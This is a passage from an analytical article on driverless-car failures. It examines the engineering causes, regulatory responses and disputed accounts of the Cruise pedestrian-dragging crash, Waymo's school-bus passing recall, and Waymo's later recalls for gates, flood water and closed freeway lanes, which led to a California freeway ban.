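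Exponent also compares the car with a human driver, who would typically take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. Those times total more than the 2.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. A driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision within about 2.4 seconds would therefore have stopped short of the pedestrian. A slower driver would have hit her, so Exponent's view that a reasonable driver would probably not have avoided the collision may still be right for many drivers. Once she had landed in the lane, no human driver could have stopped in time.

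Koopman traces the problem further back, to when the car accelerated towards a person in its lane. If the car had held 13.5 mph from the moment she left the lane, it would have been some 20 feet further back when she landed and would have needed 8 feet to stop. That would have given the software more than a second and a half to respond, about three times as long as it took to send the brake command. This estimate assumes she would have landed in the same place.

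Koopman also argues that the acceleration was inconsistent with California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take any other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. The police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for violations, and found the driver most at fault.

### Which parts of the system failed

Cruise's software was a modular stack with an additional system for handling collisions. The table groups the links in the chain by origin and separates what the reports state from what has to be inferred.

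| Link in the chain | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that she would clear the lane | Learned prediction model | Exponent states it |
| Speeding up because of that forecast | Planner, type not disclosed | Exponent gives the reason for the speed but not the planner's design |
| No response to the likely Nissan collision | Gap in planning | Exponent states the gap but not why it existed |
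| Losing track of her | Tracking and recognition, probably learned in part | Exponent states the loss; "learned" is an inference |
| Half a second between her landing and the brake command | Not disclosed | Exponent gives only the times |
| Classing the crash as a side impact | Collision detection, probably hand-written, using a wrong position | Exponent states the wrong position; "hand-written" is an inference |
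| Moving off after the stop | Hand-designed pullover | Exponent and Cruise state it |
| Rejecting the place where it had stopped | Map error | Exponent states it |
| Failing to recognise her legs | Recognition, probably a gap in training data | Koopman's inference |
| Nobody intervening | Remote staff, who connected after the car had moved off | Quinn Emanuel's account and Koopman's merged timeline |

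Exponent describes the prediction software as an end-to-end deep-learning model, though "end-to-end" refers only to that module, not the whole car. The model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane in time, and a better model would have made the same forecast. The failure came from accelerating on the basis of that forecast without allowing for her being forced back.

The planning software also received warning of the Nissan's collision but did not use it. It checked whether either the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, but not what would happen if they hit each other. An engineer could have written a rule to slow the car when two nearby road users are about to collide, without predicting where either would end up. Koopman suggests much the same precaution. Exponent's diagram of the planning system is abstract and most of the surrounding text is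 blacked out, so the public record doesn't show whether this planner was rule-based, learned or a hybrid.

The reports disclose when tracking failed but little about why. The camera recognition that identified her as a person was almost certainly a learned model, since learned perception was standard by then. Tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next, often includes hand-written logic. Here the software kept no record that a person who had just vanished a few feet away must still be nearby, which Koopman describes as the car "forgetting" a pedestrian. One hand-written assumption did help, because the software treated any unidentified object in its way as a possible person and so braked hard.

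According to the reports, the collision system compares sensor signals with a threshold to decide whether the car has hit something. It then estimates severity from the type of object and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. It locates the impact by looking up where the software was tracking the object just before contact. At that moment the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar (laser) sensors, leaving only one leg in view, bent up and out towards the next lane. The tracked position was therefore wrong, and the system recorded a side impact.

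Recognising her as a pedestrian would not have changed this, because the collision system treats everything that isn't a motor vehicle the same way. Exponent therefore concludes that the intermittent recognition did not contribute to the dragging. The system needed her position, which it did not have.

Cruise designed its cars to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a person. After a side impact, they were supposed to make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over to the edge of the road. The software followed this rule, but it had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Koopman considers the rule itself a mistake too, because a car that has hit a person with its side could also do harm by moving.

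The dragging seems to have required one more error. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for that manoeuvre, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. In its public statement, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause. That ranking is reasonable if the aim is to find the most dangerous fault, but correcting either the map or the impact location would apparently have prevented the dragging.

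The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera throughout. Exponent reports that the software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that the software's training data contained no images of legs sticking out from under the car. This is plausible because a fleet would hardly ever record such a scene. Engineers could have added staged or simulated images, but only if someone had thought of the situation beforehand.

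### Too late for remote assistance

Cruise's remote assistance staff worked in Arizona and did not supervise the cars continuously. The car sent them a request, but Cruise had not programmed it to wait for an answer before moving. It started moving 1.83 seconds after the impact. According to Koopman's timeline, the staff connected within 5 seconds, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

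What the staff saw is uncertain. According to a Cruise employee's notes from about a week later, one operator reported that the pedestrian was flung onto the hood and that the bumps were audible, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator because Cruise had laid off staff by the time the firm learned of them. Mathews (2024) reports in the *Fortune* article *In a single night* that the first video to reach the control room lasted three seconds, and that the car had begun to pull over before the video arrived.

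Even an operator who understood the scene at once would have had only a few seconds to react, so the delay was more a fault in the design than in the staff's performance. The staff's later conduct is easier to criticise, because they knew that the car had hit a person, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash.

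Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car would probably have prevented the dragging by shutting off the automation, and might have slowed the car before the first impact. That seems right about the dragging, which began from a standstill. The claim about the first impact is less certain, because the driver would have had to react to the Nissan's collision within about 2.4 seconds.

### The limits of the minimal risk condition

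Exponent says that Cruise introduced the pullover so that a car could reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. Koopman points out that, despite its name, a minimal risk condition need not be the lowest-risk state available, and that SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the term, does not claim to cover safety.

Leaving a traffic lane makes sense because another driver may hit a stationary car. Cruise had also faced months of criticism over stranded cars that blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design, but the reports don't include this explanation. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, five times as far as the car went.

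A safeguard meant for mechanical faults made the car stop sooner. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive. In the third state the car pulls over, in the fourth it slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth it stops quickly in its lane. The slipping wheel put the car into one of these states. Exponent says this triggered an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to come to rest, and Koopman thinks it is better described as a gradual stop.

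These states describe the car's condition, but a car in perfect working order can still be dangerous to move. Exponent found no hardware failure and no code that failed to run as intended. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Koopman uses the crash as an example of why safety work has to cover more than malfunctions.

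A car that has just hit someone is especially poorly placed to judge whether to move. Its body may hide the person from its sensors, the crash may have damaged some of them, and people and vehicles may be in places that its software is unlikely to predict. Koopman recommends that the car locate every vulnerable person, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance if it cannot. In this crash the staff connected within about 5 seconds, so the delay would have been minor compared with the harm it could have prevented. This rule would still depend on the staff being able to see the right camera.

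A learned planner might not have done better. Its training data would probably have contained no examples of a driver pulling away with someone under the car, so it would have had none to learn from. A collision check on the planned path might not have caught the danger either, because the software was not tracking the pedestrian. People stop after an impact because they feel the bump and know what it could mean. Cruise's car also detected the impact, but its rules responded with a manoeuvre when they should have kept the car still.

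### Bad driver, bad luck or bad design

Quinn Emanuel and Cruise both begin their accounts with the hit-and-run driver. Quinn Emanuel writes that the accident would not have happened but for that driver, but acknowledges that the pullover made things worse. Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent attributes the first impact to the Nissan throwing the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, and lists the software's failure to anticipate this as a contributing factor. It also states that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

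Koopman accepts most of these facts but disagrees about which ones matter, arguing that blaming the Nissan's driver does nothing to make the next robotaxi safer and that this driver had no part in the pullover. Koopman also criticises Exponent for changing its standard of comparison. Exponent relies on the machine's confidence in its forecast when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian, but compares the car with an ordinary human driver when it fails to anticipate a collision or brake in time.

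Exponent's findings support Koopman on the dragging, because Exponent traced it to the software's estimate of the impact location, the map and the choice of response, all of which Cruise controlled. Cruise's responsibility for its car's initial impact with the pedestrian is more debatable. The Nissan's driver created the danger, and the Cruise car missed a chance to reduce it, as many human drivers would have.

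Much of the dispute is about what Cruise should have foreseen. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" when engineers asked whether to ground the fleet, and he and the chief operating officer decided to keep it running. Other staff called the idea of predicting such a collision an "insane hypothetical". The crash seems to fit the definition of an edge case, but Koopman replies that a vehicle throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable. The designers only needed to make the car slow down near a developing crash and stay still after hitting what might be a person, which did not require predicting the exact sequence.

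Cruise's own estimate also weakens the argument from rarity. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. Koopman notes that road deaths are commonly counted per 100 million miles, so such collisions are frequent enough to affect a fleet's safety record.

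Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and criticises Cruise for blacking out even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman likewise advises readers to assume that the reports present the company in the best light. Both of Koopman's papers depend on those reports, so they cannot supply the details about tracking or planning that the reports leave out. Smith also objects to summarising the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", because this omits both the human driver who hit her and fled and the company's failure to tell the public the truth.

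### The recall and the end of Cruise

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. The fix changed only the collision detection subsystem, and the company said that with the update the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the official version of the filing, gives the cause as "NR", for "not reported". It states that the car wrongly treated the crash as a side impact, but does not mention that an obstructed sensor view and a map error contributed.

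The recall did not cover the acceleration towards the pedestrian, the lack of response to the Nissan's collision, the lost track or the late braking. Cruise may have changed some of these in other updates. It said in January 2024 that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues", but didn't list them. The filing also doesn't describe how the new version decides when to stay still. If it does so more often after ambiguous collisions, some cars that would have pulled over will block a lane instead. That is probably a good tradeoff when a person may be involved, but it can delay other road users and make more work for the staff who fetch the cars.

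Cruise's service in California ended mainly because of how the company handled the facts. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but its representatives did not mention it in the meetings. They relied on a video of the whole event, which a poor internet connection interrupted in several meetings. Reporters saw a version that ended before the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company soon stopped its fleet across the United States. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Mathews reports a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the pedestrian and a proposed state fine of $112,500.

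The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had opened a broader investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. Its closing note, *ODI Resume* (2025), records five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. Quinn Emanuel had repeated Cruise's statement that the October crash was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and the note gives no dates that would explain the difference. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because the recall dealt with behaviour after a collision and Cruise had ceased operating. It did not decide whether the cars had been too ready to drive towards people in the road.

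## Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off and the stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, folds back in. From September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them too early. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault.

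A fleet of this size regularly encounters stopped school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told US senators that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters every single week", CBS News reported. These encounters are difficult because a special law applies to a scene that otherwise resembles ordinary traffic.

### A courtesy feature and a new forecast

In its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a cause that involved two parts of its software. One was the features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other was the method for predicting what other road users intend to do, which Waymo changed in its release of 20 August 2025.

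The failure began after the car had correctly stopped, or started to stop, for a bus with its red lights flashing. With the new prediction method, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The courtesy features then made the car clear the way by driving past the stop arm. Waymo doesn't give the forecasts, but the new method may have predicted that the bus was about to pull away or that it needed the space where the car was standing.

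The behaviour required both the courtesy features and the new forecasting method. The courtesy features were already there before August, but Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with the new release. Without those features, the new method might have made the same forecasts, but nothing would have prompted the car to move in response.

The software also prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped, and Waymo's remedy reversed that order for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. The filing doesn't mention a return to the old prediction method. If the new method stayed in use, its forecasts could still interact badly with other old features.

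The filing also does not state whether the new prediction method was learned. Waymo's research papers describe learned prediction models. One of them, MotionLM (2023), forecasts the movements of several road users much as a language model predicts the next word. A learned method is therefore likely, but the papers don't show what was in the August release. The courtesy features appear to be hand-written. If both inferences are right, the failure came from the interaction between a learned component and an older rule, both of which may have worked as designed.

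### From the first event to the recall

| Date | Event, according to Waymo's filing |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release goes into broad use |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on before the stop arm folds in |
| 25 September to 14 November | Dates of the 12 citations (traffic tickets) that Waymo links to the fault |
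| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to issue a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

By the time Waymo filed the recall, every car had the update, and Waymo considered the repair finished.

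NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October because of a news report about an incident in Atlanta that also happened on 22 September. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA describes a car that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Neither document states that this was the first event in Waymo's table.

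Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta incident. It said that the bus was partly blocking the car's path and that the sensors could not detect the lights or the stop sign, according to EVMagz. The recall remedy would not help with this visibility problem, because a car can't give priority to a signal it hasn't detected.

### Violations that the recall does not explain

Most of the evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

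Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault that its recall addressed, so at least seven of the 19 violations probably had some other cause. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported that in some videos, Waymo cars did not stop for the bus at all. That doesn't fit the recalled fault, in which the car stops and then leaves too soon.

The district also complained that five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured it that updates were in place. These violations are weak evidence that the hotfix failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The hotfix did not reach the last cars until 17 November, and the 19 violations ran only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

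Later violations are harder to explain this way. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By mid-January the total had reached 24 violations.

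Waymo's cars committed five violations in the roughly five school weeks after the hotfix, allowing for holidays. The rate had fallen from about 1.5 a week to about one, a small change that could be chance. Waymo said in the same period that it had seen "material improvement". It also told FOX 7 Austin that its work with the district involved collecting data on light patterns and conditions. This suggests that recognising the bus's signals was still a problem, separate from the priority order that the recall corrected.

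### One wrong answer from Michigan

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can make recommendations but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation in January 2026. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on the morning of 12 January.

An empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind did the same, but nobody crashed.

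The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the trade magazine *School Bus Fleet* went too far in headlining its report *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB doesn't say what images the agent saw, how long they had to answer, or why the software was unsure about a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight.

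The November remedy could have worked as intended here and still not have kept the car in place, because it requires the car to stay put for a bus with active signals, and the agent had just told the car that there were none. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected too late to stop the car. Here the car waited for an answer, then drove past children boarding a bus because the answer was wrong. A stricter design could keep the car waiting whenever its cameras appear to show an extended stop arm, whatever the agent replies, though this would cause some needless delays.

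NHTSA had already told Waymo on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a remote worker may decide that the car can proceed.

### The school district's request to stop

Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. The request would have removed about eight hours of each school day from the cars' operational design domain. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply.

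Waymo refused, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's school district made a similar request.

Without suspending service, Koopman suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the apps that track school buses to route around them. Avoiding the buses would not have required knowing which part of the software was at fault, but it would have depended on accurate tracking data.

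### The recall query of November 2026

The NTSB added a further violation, in Austin on 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and can lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed.

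NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If NHTSA's count includes all 19 early Austin violations, at least 20 incidents must have followed the update. Public reports describe far fewer, so NHTSA may know of many that school districts have not reported.

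The update could have greatly reduced the weekly rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the hotfix was complete, while almost a year passed between then and the query. NHTSA's definition of an incident also covers any passing of a bus that is loading or has its stop arm out, which includes failures outside the recall's stated scope.

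Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March 2026. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. If it is right, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. There were about 20 school weeks between late March and early November, and at the autumn 2025 rate, Austin's cameras alone would have caught some 30 violations. But citations miss incidents in places without such cameras. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car.

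The dates suggest that the November 2025 hotfix removed one of several causes and that later changes had more effect. Waymo has not said what those changes were.

### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. Austin's district records a little over 7,000 such violations a year, and five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. Waymo said it was committed to performing better than human-driven vehicles around school buses. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

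*Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion piece in School Transportation News, counts 25 violations by just over 100 Waymo cars in Austin, or about one for every four cars. The rate for the area's 2.1 million vehicles was one in 263, which makes Waymo's rate about 65 times higher.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's figures of 2 million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars imply about 1,000 miles a week for each car. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, the gap per mile falls to about 16 times. Many of the 2.1 million vehicles also never go near one of the district's buses, which would narrow the gap further. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'.

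All of these estimates support the same conclusion, but none of them measures violations per stopped bus encountered, which would be the fairest comparison. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number and a similar one for human drivers would make the dispute fairly easy to settle.

Waymo also cites its overall safety record, telling FOX 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. But a fleet could be safer overall and still be worse than human drivers around school buses. A good overall record is a poor reason to leave a known fault in place when a temporary limit on driving hours would contain it.

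### Testing an update against old abilities

Engineers call the loss of a working ability after an update a regression. Koopman argues that there were two troubling possibilities: the cars might have been passing stopped buses all along without Waymo noticing or acting, or the behaviour might have been new and got through the company's checks. Waymo's filing supports the second possibility for the fault in the recall.

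The August release weakens any argument that rests on miles already driven. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but those miles could not show how the release's new prediction method would behave next to a school bus.

A test of the prediction method alone could easily have missed the problem. A stopped bus eventually pulls away, so a method that expects this might score well on average. The harm appears only when the forecast reaches the courtesy features and the car moves. A simulated test that ends once the car has stopped would also miss the problem, because the fault occurs while the car is waiting.

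Timing may also have hidden the problem. The release came out a day after Austin's school year began, so any road testing over the summer would have involved few school buses.

A better check would replay recorded school bus stops in closed loop with every new release, and pass the software only if the car stays put until the signals are off. If a new version failed at one stop in 500, a test with 100 stops would reveal the fault only 18% of the time, while one with 1,500 would reveal it 95% of the time. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it should have enough recordings. The recordings would also have to vary, since buses seen only from ahead and behind would not test an approach from a side street like the one in Atlanta.

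Monitoring after release caught the first known event, which had not led to a citation, but the hotfix took another 56 days to complete. All 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault date from those 56 days. Reverting to the previous release might have prevented many of them, but it would also have undone any improvements in the August release. The November update also passed Waymo's validation, and it combined the fix with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, so it needed the same test as the release it repaired.

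## Closed freeway lanes, flood water and gates: Waymo's other recalls

Four of Waymo's other recalls were for cars that drove into hazards instead of stopping. One recall covered gates and chains, one covered flood water, and two covered closed freeway lanes. Waymo didn't name the software component responsible in its reports to NHTSA, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned model or a hand-written rule failed. But the reports' wording often indicates whether the car missed the hazard or detected it and responded badly.

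### Gates and chains

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo in May 2024 after 22 reports of unexpected driving that had led to crashes or possible traffic violations, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024). The agency first asked about seven collisions with gates or chains, and Waymo later reported nine more. The 16 collisions happened between December 2022 and December 2024 and injured nobody.

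Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. In its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes collisions with barriers to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded. The report doesn't give the number of collisions for each, and the entry under "cause" is "not reported".

Both explanations are plausible. If the rows of a laser scanner are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so much of a 1-centimetre-thick chain across a driveway can fall between two rows. When a few laser points do hit the chain, the software has to decide whether they belong to something solid. If it braked for every faint cluster of points, it would also brake for exhaust fumes and long grass. A gate is easier to detect, but it can close a road at night that was open in the morning, and the map may still show a road.

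Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weak point and was working on updates when NHTSA began asking about them. The main update came out on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions but gives no rate for before or after. The last collision on its list happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo doesn't say which version that car was running.

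Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall in May 2025 to meet reporting obligations. Every car had received the update more than four months earlier, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. The date of a Waymo recall is therefore a poor guide to when the cars had the fault.

### Flood water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and recalled the software of 3,791 vehicles. According to the report, the defect is that on higher-speed roads a car "may slow but not stop" for such water.

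The software detected the water well enough, but its response was too weak. Slowing down is right for a puddle because it preserves grip, but it does much less to protect a car from deep water. Ignoring leaks, a 2.2-tonne car with a floor area of 8 square metres begins to float when the water is about 27 centimetres above its floor, however slowly it is moving. Cameras and lasers can't reliably measure the depth of muddy water, so the software has to act on the probability that it is too deep.

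Suppose stopping in a fast lane carries a penalty of 5, because another driver may run into the car, and losing control in deep water carries a penalty of 100. The car should stop whenever the chance of deep water is above 5%. If the penalty for stopping were set too high, at 30, the car would keep going until the chance reached 30%. Waymo hasn't disclosed how its software makes this choice, but the defect affects only higher-speed roads, where stopping is most dangerous, which would fit a stopping penalty of this kind.

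Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions that raise the risk of floods on faster roads. Waymo calls these restrictions "additional", so earlier limits probably existed and failed to keep this car out of the water. The new restrictions also have a gap, since a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

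Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA replied that the company would have to submit an amended report describing the remedy.

### Freeway work zones in spring 2026

According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, Waymo prepared for freeways by driving millions of miles on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and created extra scenarios by varying the behaviour of its car and other road users. It also worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol (CHP). Its cars still had trouble with roadworks.

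In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the work zone, put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

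In the second explanation, the planner compares costs, as in the parked van example. Suppose a lorry is drifting towards the car, and staying in lane costs 10 while crossing a line of cones costs 8. The car then crosses the cones into an empty freeway lane, where the planner will favour driving fast unless the software penalises speed in work zones.

Johns (2026), in *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, reports a ride in May that fits this pattern. The passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones on Highway 101 and "sped up straight away". A patrol car followed, with someone shouting at the Waymo to stop. A passenger can't tell what the software was trying to avoid, so we can't determine from his account which of Waymo's explanations applied.

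All 13 entries happened on three days. Waymo doesn't say whether the cars entered at the same places, but cars with identical software will tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Human drivers also misread cones, but one driver's error is less useful for predicting what the next driver will do. Thirteen is a minimum, because Waymo mentions "other events" without listing them.

The Phoenix closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps beforehand. Those markings would help when a car misses a sign, but not when a crew moves its cones during the night.

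Waymo again suspended freeway driving after 18 May and, according to NHTSA, reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles on 12 June. The new software recognises work zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is a useful fallback because the software need not be certain that the car is in a work zone, and a lower speed limits the danger if the other two measures fail. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in work zones and gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

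Cars began receiving this software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. Both dates could be right if Waymo brought the service back in stages.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Between 1 October and 6 November 2026, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes NHTSA's notice for the resulting recall, 26E086. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and a few days later three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Judging only from the phrase "reduce exposure", the update may have mainly kept cars away from closures and done less to improve how they recognised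 them.

Sources disagree about whether the last three entries happened before or after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the date 9 November from the recall documents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the entries in the previous week, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives 5 November, a day before the update. The recall documents are the better source, so the update probably failed to stop these three cars.

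It is also unclear how much the June software had helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The totals are similar, but Waymo has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, and its own restrictions kept them off some freeways for part of the spring. If there were no entries between late June and 1 October, the June software may have worked until something changed, such as more freeway driving, more roadworks or a regression in a later release, like the one behind the school bus recall.

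### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or hold the traffic behind them while a crew clears a hazard. CHP officers were running one on northbound Interstate 280 to clear debris when a driverless Waymo reached the queue near John Daly Boulevard. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the stopped lane. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

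The sources disagree on this date too. Potter gives Friday 6 November. Maxwell (2026) wrote in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* on Wednesday 11 November that the video was from Tuesday (10 November). Rivers also places the incident a day after the three Route 101 entries. The later date has more support, and it would mean that California acted the next day.

Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, writes that the car couldn't recognise the blockade. That is plausible, but the video doesn't show whether the software treated the patrol cars as slow traffic or recognised a police operation and still gave too much priority to getting past it. Either way, the opening was physically clear, so a check for collisions alone would probably have allowed the car through until the officers moved.

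### California's order and the national withdrawal

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. The order covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. He said that the traffic break had also contributed, and that the incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the entries on 18 May.

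Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, though the DMV has no authority outside California. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had offered these trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter counts 15 operating areas but names the same five. Stopping everywhere was consistent with the fault, since a coned-off lane in Miami presents much the same problem as one in Burlingame. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

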